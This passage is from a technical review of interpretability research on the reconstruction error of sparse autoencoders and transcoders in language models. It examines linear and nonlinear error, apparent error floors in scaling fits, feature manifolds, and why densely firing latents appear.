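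The comparison may also favour linear error for a reason unrelated to absent features. Linear error is the activation multiplied by a matrix, apart from a constant. If the activation is a sum of features $w_i y_i$, the linear error contains the same features at the same strengths, with each direction $y_i$ replaced by $By_i$:

$$Bx = \sum_i w_i\, By_i + B\,\text{Dense}(x)$$

A feature that the original dictionary has already learned stays in this sum unless the matrix removes its direction completely. So an autoencoder trained on the linear error may find interpretable latents for features that the original dictionary already has. The high score on the length test could also be partly due to the activation, whose own length is almost perfectly predictable.

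A second dictionary may also recover signals that the first one left out because too few latents could fire. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a weighted sum of several autoencoders is equivalent to a single reconstruction using all their latents. Adding a dictionary trained on the error therefore increases the number of active latents as well as the width. In the earlier example with a hundred weak parts and ten active latents, a second pass over the error with the same dictionary could recover the next ten parts, even though the dictionary was not missing any directions.

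*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) adapts an existing autoencoder to a particular domain by training a second autoencoder on the first one's errors on text from that domain, then adding the two outputs. Showing that the new latents represent features missing from the original dictionary would also require comparing them with that dictionary's latents. The difference in FVU that Engels and colleagues report doesn't provide this comparison.

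### Absent features or a dense component?

Even if a dictionary reconstructed its learned features perfectly, linear prediction couldn't distinguish features missing from the dictionary from a dense component. For example, suppose an activation has four perpendicular directions, and the dictionary reconstructs the first two exactly and ignores the other two. The third contains a feature that appears on one token in a thousand with strength 10, so its variance is about 0.1. The fourth contains Gaussian noise with variance 0.1. A matrix that keeps the last two directions and sets the first two to zero predicts the whole error exactly, so $R^2$ is 100% for both the rare feature and the noise.

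The best linear prediction depends only on means, variances and covariances. These can be identical for a signal that is almost always zero and one that varies on every token, so the quality of the regression's fit doesn't show whether a signal is sparse.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge this in their model, where linear error comes mostly from absent features and the dense component. To separate the two, they extrapolate to infinitely wide dictionaries. If absent features disappear in that limit, any remaining linear error would be an estimate of the dense component.

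Rare features and a dense component may not be the only possible explanations for linear error. A commenter on the LessWrong post *what is the functional role of sae errors* suggested that it might contain weak signals that each occupy several dimensions. An autoencoder would need several latents to represent such a signal, and doing so would reduce its loss only slightly, as with the many small parts in the previous section. The suggestion is untested, but it would explain how an error can be linearly predictable and still be hard for a wider dictionary to learn.

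### Could the linear map just be undoing shrinkage?

Uniform shrinkage would make the error roughly a scaled copy of the activation. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations. To check whether this shrinkage explained their result, they measured the cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation. Pure shrinkage would give a value close to 1, but they found about 0.5.

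This rules out uniform shrinkage as the main explanation, but not uneven shrinkage. Suppose the latents responsible for a quarter of the activation's squared length all fire 20% too weakly, while the others are exact and point in perpendicular directions. The error is then a scaled copy of that part of the activation. Its cosine with the whole activation is $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$, the same as the measured value, and a linear map predicts the error perfectly.

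A component that is simply missing from the reconstruction, and has a quarter of the activation's squared length, would also have a cosine of 0.5 with the activation. There is some evidence that part of the linear error comes from the encoder, since a stronger method for choosing latent activations slightly reduced the total error but barely changed the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues suggest that this method corrects simple linear errors such as shrinkage.

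### Testing the method on synthetic activations

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Engels and colleagues tested their decomposition on vectors with known components. They used a layer-20 Gemma Scope autoencoder's reconstructions, which are exact sparse sums of its dictionary directions, as synthetic activations. They then passed these activations back through the same autoencoder and simulated each kind of error separately. They removed latents from the dictionary to simulate absent features, added Gaussian noise to the synthetic activations to simulate a dense component, and added Gaussian noise to the autoencoder's output to simulate introduced error.

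The estimated dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise added to the activations, and only 0.10 with the amount added to the output. The estimated introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise and 0.14 with the activation noise. Engels and colleagues note that, because the 0.14 correlation isn't zero, a dense component might also contribute to nonlinear error.

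This test shows less about real introduced error than the correlations suggest. The synthetic introduced error is random noise added to the output, which can't be predicted from the activation, so it is nonlinear by design. An encoder's real mistakes are a fixed function of the activation and can be partly linear, as in the threshold example above. Correlation also measures only whether an estimate rises and falls with the true amount, so an estimate that was always half the true amount would still have a correlation of 1.

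The method failed when Engels and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones. They built activations from 100,000 random vectors in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and simulated a dictionary by leaving some of the vectors out. They added no noise, so the error came only from the missing vectors. If the method worked, the reconstruction and the linear prediction together should have explained all the variance, however many vectors were missing. Instead, the explained variance followed a parabola and was lowest when an intermediate number of vectors were missing.

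A simplified calculation shows why. There are far more vectors than dimensions, so the captured and missing features share the same space. Suppose that the dictionary perfectly captures a share $p$ of the variance, and that the captured and missing parts are uncorrelated and both spread evenly over all dimensions. Any direction in the activation then contains the missing part in the same proportion, $1 - p$. The best linear prediction of the missing part is $(1 - p)x$, after subtracting the mean, and the variance it leaves unexplained is

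$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = p(1-p)$$

This nonlinear FVU is zero if the dictionary captures nothing or everything, and peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$. For a dictionary with an FVU of 0.25, it would be 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. The linear map would predict a quarter of the error, and the other three quarters would count as nonlinear even though the dictionary had introduced no error.

Engels and colleagues point out that random vectors are a poor model of language-model activations, which is a reasonable argument against treating this failure as decisive. A linear map also predicts about half of some real errors, more than this calculation would give for an FVU of 0.25, so the missing part of a real activation seems easier to separate from the rest. But it's unclear how separate it is, because the successful test used directions that an autoencoder had already learned, and the directions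 it hasn't learned may overlap more with the others.

Nonlinear error therefore overstates introduced error if absent features overlap with learned ones, and understates it if the dictionary's mistakes are partly linear. Both effects may occur in the same dictionary, and the regression can't show how much they cancel.

### A repeat on medical text

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, repeated the three regressions at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They trained residual-stream autoencoders on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope dictionaries trained on general text. Across a range of widths and sparsity levels, the medical autoencoders had smaller errors. Linear regressions also predicted the length and direction of these errors less accurately.

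O'Neill and colleagues conclude that their dictionaries had learned linear features that the general dictionaries left in the error. This agrees with the idea that absent features make up part of linear error. But the result could also arise if medical text varies along fewer independent directions than general text, since the same number of active latents could then capture more of a dense component.

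They describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, but its nonlinear part grew in their results. They report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical dictionaries, and this measure is a share of the activation's total variance, not of the error. The total error fell because its linear part shrank by more than the nonlinear part grew. By the identity derived above, the medical dictionaries' reconstructions were also less linear as functions of the activation.

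### What changes for a transcoder

The regressions discussed so far all concern autoencoders on the residual stream. A transcoder's target, the MLP output $y$, isn't usually a linear function of its input $x$. We can split both the target and the prediction into their best linear approximations and a remainder:

$$y = Lx + \rho(x), \qquad \hat{y} = Tx + \tau(x)$$

$$y - \hat{y} = \underbrace{(L - T)\,x}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{\rho(x) - \tau(x)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

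Constants are omitted. For an autoencoder, $\rho$ is zero and nonlinear error comes entirely from the dictionary. For a transcoder, it also includes any of the MLP layer's nonlinear computation that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

Suppose an MLP layer detects when two independent input features occur together, each of which is on for 10% of tokens. Its output feature is sparse, since it is on for only 1% of tokens, and it has a single direction. The best linear prediction adds the two inputs with equal weights and explains only 18% of the output feature's variance. If a transcoder has no latent for this feature, the other 82% of the resulting error's variance is nonlinear in the transcoder's input. An autoencoder on the MLP output that lacked the same feature could leave an error that was entirely linear in its own input.

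The size of this effect depends on the layer. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) measured how much of each MLP layer's output the best linear map from its input explains in three small 12-layer models. In GPT-2 small, the map explained 99.6% of the third layer's output and 22% of the ninth's. In Pythia-160m, which has the same width and activation function, it explained between 45% and 99%, and the peaks were at different layers than in GPT-2 small.

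A transcoder that always returned the mean output would have an FVU of 1 at each of these layers. Its error would be almost entirely linear at GPT-2's third layer and mostly nonlinear at its ninth. This difference would come from the layers, so it wouldn't be evidence about missing features or dictionary quality. A study of transcoder errors would therefore also need to report how linear the MLP layer is.

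Adding simple products of inputs doesn't make it easy to predict the part of these layers' output that the linear map misses. Whipp added 16 learned product terms to the linear map, which raised explained variance by less than one percentage point in the median layer and by at most 13 points in any layer. By contrast, *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) reports quadratic approximations that explained over 95% of the output variance in the networks it studied. The results don't directly conflict, because the networks were different and the quadratic approximations could use all pairs of inputs instead of 16 products.

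One could also predict the transcoder's error from the true MLP output instead of the input. This would be closer to the original regression, because the predictor would contain any output feature that the transcoder omitted. It would show whether the transcoder consistently leaves out certain directions, whereas predicting from the input shows how much of the missing computation is linear.

Neither regression seems to have been published for a transcoder, or for an autoencoder on MLP outputs. The closest evidence comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who approximated MLP layers by keeping only the most active neurons on each token and applying a learned linear correction to their combined output. Adding a second linear map, directly from the layer's input, lowered the FVU in every model and at every number of neurons they tested. Part of what the most active neurons leave out is therefore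 linearly predictable from the MLP input.

The FVU of ordinary transcoders fell between the values with and without the second map. But this experiment doesn't show how much of a transcoder's own error is linear. Shabalin and Piotrowski removed weak neurons instead of using a learned dictionary, and they trained the linear maps to match the model's predictions as well as to minimise reconstruction error.

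The source of the error is easier to identify in the model from *Sparse Transformer* (2026), where each MLP layer's output is, by construction, a sum of a fixed number of active neurons' output vectors. An autoencoder trained on these outputs had 3.8 times the normalised squared error of a transcoder trained on the same layer. The outputs have no dense component beyond these sums, so a dictionary can leave a sizeable error even when its target is exactly sparse. Running the regressions on this model would show how much of the error can be linearly predicted from the input when the error is known to come from missing features and the dictionary's own mistakes.

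## Does the error vanish as dictionaries grow?

Wider dictionaries make smaller errors at a fixed $L_0$, but in residual-stream autoencoders the error seems to level off well above zero. This may not be a true floor, because an error that kept falling very slowly would give almost the same measurements. Dictionaries that replace MLP layers also improve with width, but the clearest measurements cover too narrow a range of widths to reveal a floor.

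### The constant in the GPT-4 fit

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of many widths on the residual stream of GPT-4, at a layer five sixths of the way through the model. A power law plus a constant fitted the error substantially better than a power law alone. For $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active, their fit is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} \;+\; e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

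Here $L$ is comparable to FVU. Only the first term depends on width. For $k = 32$, the formula becomes

$$L(n,32) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.199$$

At 16 million latents, the width of their largest autoencoder, the first term is 0.10 and the total error is 0.30. The other 0.20, two thirds of the error, would remain however many latents they added.

Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 active latents makes extra width more useful, increasing the exponent from 0.163 to 0.221, but lowers the constant only slightly, from 0.199 to 0.177. The formula applies only when $k$ is far below the model's dimension, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that dimension.

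At first, Gao and colleagues saw no clear reason for a constant. They suggested that the activations might contain some unstructured noise, which extra width hardly helps to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues later put the suggestion more broadly, saying that the activations might contain components with denser structure than ordinary features.

The size of the constant is uncertain too. A second fit in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* relates the error to training compute $C$, measured as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4:

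$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

This constant is less than half as large. The first formula reaches 0.09 only above 300,000 active latents per token, far outside its valid range. Both curves describe autoencoders for the same model, so the extrapolated floor depends heavily on how the curve is fitted.

### Splitting the error at one layer of Gemma 2

Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to Gemma Scope autoencoders at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using those with an $L_0$ closest to 60. They also fitted a horizontal line to the nonlinear error, the part that no linear map from the activation predicts. For width $W$, the fits are

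$$\text{FVU}(W) = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}, \qquad \text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 0.122$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the linear error, and letting the width grow without limit splits that into a part that disappears and a part that stays:

| Width | Total FVU | Nonlinear error | Linear error that remains | Linear error that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.311 | 0.122 | 0.064 | 0.125 |
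| 131k | 0.251 | 0.122 | 0.064 | 0.065 |
| 1M | 0.219 | 0.122 | 0.064 | 0.033 |
| No limit | 0.186 | 0.122 | 0.064 | 0 |

Engels and colleagues attribute the last column to absent features. If they are right, these features cause 40% of the error at 16k latents and 15% at 1 million. Halving the error they cause takes about nine times as many latents, and bringing the total error to within 0.01 of its floor would take about 47 million. Engels and colleagues use the remaining linear error, 0.064, as their estimate of the dense component.

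The total error can't be smaller than its nonlinear part, so if the nonlinear error stayed at 0.122 however large the dictionary, the total error could never fall below 0.122. But the flat line is an extrapolation from two layers, layer 20 of the 9B model and layer 12 of the 2B model. At the other four layers where Engels and colleagues varied the width (5 and 19 in the 2B model, 9 and 31 in the 9B model), the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew. They consider this result uncertain because Gemma Scope has few autoencoders with comparable $L_0$ at those layers. Nonlinear error also falls as more latents are active, so the level of the line depends on sparsity.

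### Large dictionaries fail on the same tokens

Wide autoencoders mostly fail on the same tokens as narrow ones, which average error alone cannot show. For every pair of widths at layer 20, Engels and colleagues multiplied the squared length of the smaller autoencoder's error on each token by a single number, chosen to best predict the larger one's error. The predictions were good, though they got worse as the difference between the widths grew.

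They also plotted the two parts of the error separately for a sample of 100 tokens. On individual tokens, the linear part shrank as the dictionary grew wider, while the nonlinear part mostly stayed the same. Adding the length of the nonlinear error to the prediction reduced its unexplained variance by up to 5%. They attribute all of this to the dense component and introduced error, which they expect to stay roughly constant on each token as the dictionary grows.

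A small autoencoder can therefore be used to predict which text a large one will reconstruct badly. The result is weaker evidence that some error would remain however large the dictionary grew. By the fit above, an autoencoder with 1 million latents still has 71% of the error of one with 16k. If the extra latents removed 29% of the error on every token, the small autoencoder's errors would predict the large one's perfectly, even if the error eventually fell to zero with further growth. Text with many very rare features would also be hard for both autoencoders, because neither would have learned those features.

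### Dictionaries that replace MLP layers

The largest MLP replacements also leave a sizeable error. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 10 million latents for a small 18-layer model, and it had an error of 11.5%. Their CLT with 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, but it had a much more capable model to approximate. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern for autoencoders. At a fixed $k$, larger language models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the number of latents grew.

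Ameisen and colleagues attribute the remaining error partly to dictionaries that are too small to have a latent for every concept. Their results can't show how much width alone would help, because they controlled sparsity through a penalty. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that $L_0$ changes with the number of latents under such a penalty.

Zhuo and colleagues fixed $L_0$ exactly in their CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. On each token, the dictionary ranks the latents of all layers together by the size of what they would write to the model, and keeps the top 360. With 32,768 latents per layer, the FVU averaged over layers was 27.1%. It was 27.6% in a version that kept exactly ten latents active in every layer, also 360 in total.

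FVU varied widely between layers around this average. With ten active latents per layer, it was about 5 to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. The flexible version moved active latents towards the layers with high FVU, giving layer 16 an average of 14.4. This lowered the FVU of layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, so an uneven need for active latents explains little of the high error there.

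Zhuo and colleagues then varied the number of latents per layer, $m$, from 8,192 to 32,768, and the average number active per layer, $k$, from 5 to 20. They changed one at a time and found

$$\text{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16}, \qquad \text{FVU} \propto k^{-0.13}$$

Doubling the width therefore removes about 11% of the error. Halving the error through width alone would take about 76 ($2^{1/0.16}$) times as many latents, if the law continued to hold. That would raise the number of latents per layer from 32,768 to 2.5 million, for a total of 90 million. Each latent in this CLT writes to 18.5 layers on average, so the dictionary would have about 7 trillion parameters, compared with 8 billion in the model it explains.

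Halving the error by raising $k$ alone would take about 200 times as many active latents, or some 2,000 per layer. The model has only 4,096 dimensions, so this would no longer be a sparse description. If the effects of $k$ and dictionary size multiply, which Zhuo and colleagues didn't test, increasing both 11-fold would be enough to halve the error.

### Could a slow decline look like a floor?

On a plot with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line and a power law plus a constant bends. For an error of $A n^{-\alpha} + B$, the downward slope at width $n$ is

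$$\alpha \times \frac{A n^{-\alpha}}{A n^{-\alpha} + B}$$

which is the exponent multiplied by the share of the error that width can still remove. In the Gemma fit, this slope falls from 0.13 at 16k latents to 0.05 at 1 million. The first doubling of width removes 8% of the error and the last removes less than 4%.

This bend is the evidence for a floor, and it is small compared with the range of the measurements. A plain power law through the same values at 16k and 1 million latents has an exponent of 0.084. At 131k latents, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, it predicts an FVU of 0.261, and the curve with a constant predicts 0.251. Choosing between the curves therefore depends on a difference of one percentage point in the middle of the range, yet at a billion latents the plain power law would give an FVU of 0.12 and the curve with a constant 0.19.

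Zhuo and colleagues tested their CLTs over an even narrower range, a fourfold increase in width, and did not include a constant in their fit. A steeper power law added to a 15% error floor could match their fit at the smallest and largest widths and differ from it by only 0.2 percentage points at 16,384 latents. Their measurements are therefore consistent with a floor that would make it impossible to halve the error at any width.

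In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of curve matters, using 844 residual-stream autoencoders from Gemma Scope that cover all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers have autoencoders of only two widths, which is too few to estimate a constant, but six layers have more. Three of those six are in the 2B model. At these three layers, with an $L_0$ of 50, the exponent was between 0.38 and 0.40 when the fit included a constant, and between 0.12 and 0.23 when it didn't.

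They also compared the curve with three alternatives, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The curve with the constant scored best at five of the six layers. One alternative, a sum of two power laws, can always fit at least as well, because it includes the constant as the special case where the second exponent is zero. It scored worse only because its slightly better fit didn't outweigh the penalty for another parameter. The constant is therefore an economical description of the data, but the comparison can't rule out a second part of the error that falls very slowly.

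Another problem with the Gemma curves is that the widest autoencoders may be undertrained. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an autoencoder needs to converge grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. At that rate, going from 16k to 1 million latents requires 15 times as many tokens. Zaher and colleagues report that the widest Gemma Scope autoencoders are the furthest from convergence. In the first two layers of the 9B model, the autoencoder with 131k latents even had a larger error than the one with 16k at an $L_0$ of 50. No curve that falls with width can fit such points, so they removed them before fitting, along with some whose exponents were implausible. This left 91% of the data at the six layers. Milder undertraining would pass these filters and make the curve bend, just as a floor would. This is less of a problem for the GPT-4 fit in $n$ and $k$, because Gao and colleagues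 trained those autoencoders to convergence.

A similar test for transcoders would need more widths than *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides. It includes transcoders with 16k, 64k and 256k latents at four layers of each of five Gemma 3 models, with target $L_0$ values of 10, 50 and 150. Three widths are just enough to solve for the exponent, the scale and the constant, which leaves no data to check the fit.

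Strictly speaking, the error can't have a floor, because a dictionary with unlimited latents could have a latent for every possible activation. The constant must therefore represent error that shrinks too slowly to notice at practical widths, as the error on pure Gaussian noise does.

### Rare features can be enough

A slow decline doesn't require anything unusual in the activations. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing latents among features. Suppose that feature $i$, counting from the most common, appears with probability $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Each feature is either on or off, and one latent is enough to reconstruct it. The best dictionary with $N$ latents learns the $N$ most common features, and the error comes from the rest:

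$$\sum_{i > N} p_i \;\propto\; N^{-\alpha}$$

This is a power law with no constant term, but it can be extremely flat. Nobody knows the true $\alpha$. As a speculative guide, Michaud and colleagues use earlier studies of how language models' performance improves with size, which found exponents of 0.07 and 0.34. Halving the error would take about 8 times as many latents if $\alpha$ were 0.34, and about 20,000 times as many if it were 0.07. With the lower exponent, the error would look almost constant over any range researchers could test.

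They also tried to estimate $\alpha$ from how often latents fire in Gemma Scope autoencoders. On a logarithmic plot of frequency against rank, the slopes were between −0.57 and −0.74, which they take to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. This seems to be a mistake, because the slope in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured slopes would make $\alpha$ negative. A negative value can't hold for an unlimited number of features, because the expected number active on each token would be infinite. The slopes are therefore weak evidence about the rarest features, which matter most for whether the error has a floor.

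### Feature manifolds

Michaud and colleagues mainly studied features that need more than one dimension. A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface, such as a circle for the days of the week. A circle fits in two dimensions, but an autoencoder may use many more than two latents for it. When Michaud's team trained small autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle, each latent covered an arc. Adding latents shortened the arcs and slightly lowered the training loss, and this continued for dozens of latents.

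Such a feature competes with rare features for latents. Let the loss on each feature fall as $n_i^{-\beta}$ when the dictionary gives it $n_i$ latents. At the optimum, one more latent must bring the same benefit wherever it goes, so $p_i\, n_i^{-\beta-1}$ is equal for all features that have latents. This gives

$$n_i \;\propto\; p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \;\propto\; i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to width. If $\beta$ is smaller, the sum of these shares over all features is finite, so the most common manifolds keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features.

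Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature was either on or off. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents represented the manifold. The error could then consist of ordinary sparse features and still hardly fall as the dictionary grew, so a persistent error doesn't prove that there is a dense component.

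The evidence so far suggests that real autoencoders don't behave this badly. Hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions did give a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and the higher-dimensional spheres could absorb at least 10,000 latents. But all points on a hollow sphere have the same length, as if a feature always fired at the same strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. The autoencoder had learned one latent for each direction along each axis instead of dividing the surface into small patches.

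Michaud and colleagues also looked for such patches in Gemma Scope autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. If many latents shared a low-dimensional manifold, their decoder directions would be nearly parallel. In some of the autoencoders, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one they examined closely, these neighbours never fired in more than 250 million tokens, so the pairs weren't dividing a manifold between them. They leave open whether real autoencoders are in the bad regime. Manifolds that bend through many dimensions might behave differently from their spheres.

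### Curvature and the difficult middle layers

Zaher and colleagues propose that this kind of bending explains the floor. A few active latents span a flat space, but a curved surface bends away from any flat space that touches it. The gap grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from the point of contact. A surface with $d$ dimensions can bend into as many as $d(d+1)/2$ additional directions. A value of $d = 15$ is near the low end of their estimates for the six layers with dictionaries of several widths. Such a surface could occupy up to 15 + 120 = 135 directions in total, more than the 50 active latents they consider. A signal with only 15 degrees of freedom could therefore be as hard to reconstruct as one with many small independent parts.

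They tested this on 150 artificial surfaces in a 128-dimensional space, choosing each surface's dimension and curvature independently. TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents and up to 4,096 in total reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature better predicted the error at the largest dictionary size, explaining 51% of the variation compared with 23% for dimension.

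In Gemma 2, the error of residual-stream autoencoders peaks in the middle layers, as does the estimated dimension of the activations. At the six layers where Zaher and colleagues could fit an error floor, the floor was higher where the estimated dimension and curvature were higher. But there are only three such layers in each model, and their order is the same by both estimates, so this result can't separate the effects of dimension and curvature.

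The curvature estimate may also reflect noise or differences in which sparse features are active across a neighbourhood. It compares how well a flat approximation fits the nearest 30 activations with how well it fits the nearest 200. The approximation has about as many dimensions as the estimated surface (15 to 26 at these layers), so it will capture most of the variation among 30 points almost regardless of their shape. Either noise or feature differences could then make the fit worse at 200 points, even if the activations don't lie on a curved surface.

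Zaher and colleagues argue that curvature would leave some error even in an infinitely wide dictionary. This can't be right if the dictionary may include a latent pointing at every activation. Their more cautious conclusion is that extra width reduces the error only slowly at the sizes they could study, and that it remains open whether some error would persist however wide the dictionary became.

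## Are densely firing latents artefacts or real signals?

Densely firing latents in residual-stream autoencoders seem to come from real signals in the model rather than from training failures. But the individual latents can be arbitrary, because a dictionary can often divide the same signals among its latents in many equally good ways.

### Why dense latents looked like a failure

A latent that fires on 10% to 50% of tokens seems out of place in a method designed to produce sparse codes. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts it fires on, but when it fires on a third of all tokens, those texts have little obvious in common. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that latents that fired more often tended to be less interpretable at every sparsity level they tested.

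They also pointed out that the usual sparsity penalty does little to prevent dense latents. $L_0$ is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, so it doesn't depend on how evenly firing is spread across them. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents and an $L_0$ of 10, every latent might fire on 1% of tokens, or ten latents might fire on half of all tokens while the other 990 fire on about 0.5%. The penalty is the same in both cases. This explains why dense latents can persist through training, but not why they help with reconstruction.

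### Retraining without the dense directions

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training produces dense latents regardless of the activations. They counted a latent as dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens. They trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, on a billion tokens. They then removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained new autoencoders on what was left.

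The new autoencoders learned almost no dense latents. As a control, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of an equally large set of non-dense latents, and many dense latents still appeared. Longer training didn't get rid of dense latents, and their number levelled off within about the first 100,000 steps.

Dense latents therefore depend on particular directions in the activations. The experiment doesn't show what kind of signals lie along those directions. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of many sparse features, and removing the subspace would eliminate those latents too. The control also matched the number of latents but not necessarily the amount of variance removed.

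An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn roughly the same dense subspace, but not the same dense latents within it.

### Two latents for one signed direction

Most dense latents have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. The reason is that a latent's activation can't be negative. Suppose an activation contains a signal $s$ along a direction $v$ of length 1, and $s$ can be positive or negative. One latent can use $v$ as both its encoder and decoder direction, and the other can use $-v$:

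$$z_+ = \max(s, 0), \qquad z_- = \max(-s, 0), \qquad z_+ v + z_-(-v) = s\,v$$

If $s = 3$, the activations are 3 and 0, and the reconstruction is $3v$. If $s = -2$, they are 0 and 2, and the reconstruction is $-2v$. The two latents never fire together. They are the pair of opposite latents from Dorrell's result on one-dimensional signals.

Such pairs could produce the observed firing frequencies. If $s$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, each latent fires on 50% of tokens when its threshold is zero, 31% when the threshold is half a standard deviation, and 16% when it is one standard deviation.

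Sun and colleagues measured pairing with an antipodality score. For latent $i$, it is

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos\big(e_i, e_j\big)\,\cos\big(d_i, d_j\big)$$

where $e$ and $d$ are encoder and decoder directions. A perfect pair scores (−1) × (−1) = 1, and a pair with cosines of −0.95 and −0.98 scores 0.93. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues found scores close to 1 only where both cosines were close to −1.

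Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. The same trend appeared in a TopK autoencoder for GPT-2 and in a JumpReLU autoencoder at layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, so it doesn't depend on one training method or model.

### What the dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues then examined public Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They identified six classes of dense latent, each with an automatic test:

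| Class | What the test measures | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation between the activation's component along the latent's decoder direction and the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text | Above 0.4, ignoring sign |
| Context-binding | Share of changes in the model's continuations that go in the intended direction when researchers add the latent's direction | Above 75% |
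| Nullspace | Share of the encoder direction that lies in the ten directions with the least effect on next-token scores | Above 20% |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 tokens the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, that start with the same character | At least 90% |
| Meaningful-word | How well the type of word predicts whether the latent fires (AUC, where 0.5 is chance) | Above 0.75 |
| Principal-component | Cosine similarity with the direction of greatest variance | Above 0.75 |

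Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, and latents that track distance from the start of the text appeared throughout the model. One paragraph latent was unaffected by extra newlines that Sun and colleagues inserted for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks. It makes sense for position latents to fire densely, because every token has a position and that position is constantly relevant to the model's predictions, such as when a sentence will end.

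Some latents in the middle layers are **context-binding**, meaning they fire on long runs of tokens about one topic, but the topic differs between texts. In one article, a pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference.

To test whether these directions affect what the model writes, Sun and colleagues gave it the beginning of a text and removed both latents' directions from the last token. They then added one direction back at twice the strength it had earlier in the text. Another language model judged whether the continuation resembled passages where the first latent had fired, passages where the second had, or neither. For one pair at layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in judgement were as intended.

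The judge could rarely recognise the topic when it saw passages from other texts instead. Across the 11 best pairs, the share of unclear judgements rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions work like registers that hold whatever topic is active. They can't rule out that each direction has one fixed meaning that is too abstract for the judge to recognise.

**Nullspace.** The unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into a score for every possible next token. Some directions in the residual stream hardly affect any of these scores. At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents passed the nullspace test, but three quarters of those were dense, accounting for 40% of the layer's dense latents.

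These directions can still change the model's confidence, because a normalisation step divides the residual stream by its overall size before the unembedding. Suppose the part of the residual stream that affects the scores has length 3 and a perpendicular nullspace part has length 4, for a total length of 5. Without the nullspace part, the model would divide by 3 instead of 5, so all scores would grow by a factor of 5/3 and a gap of 3 between two candidate tokens would become 5. If these were the only candidates, the probability of the favourite would rise from 95.3% to 99.3%.

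Sun and colleagues found an effect of this kind when they replaced the activation's component along each nullspace latent's direction with a constant. They measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher when the model is less certain. One latent had a far larger effect than 50 randomly chosen latents, and removing the signal that it and its partner represent lowered the entropy. The effect shrank substantially when they froze the normalisation at its original value, so much of it depends on the change in length. Some other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, and their function is still unclear.

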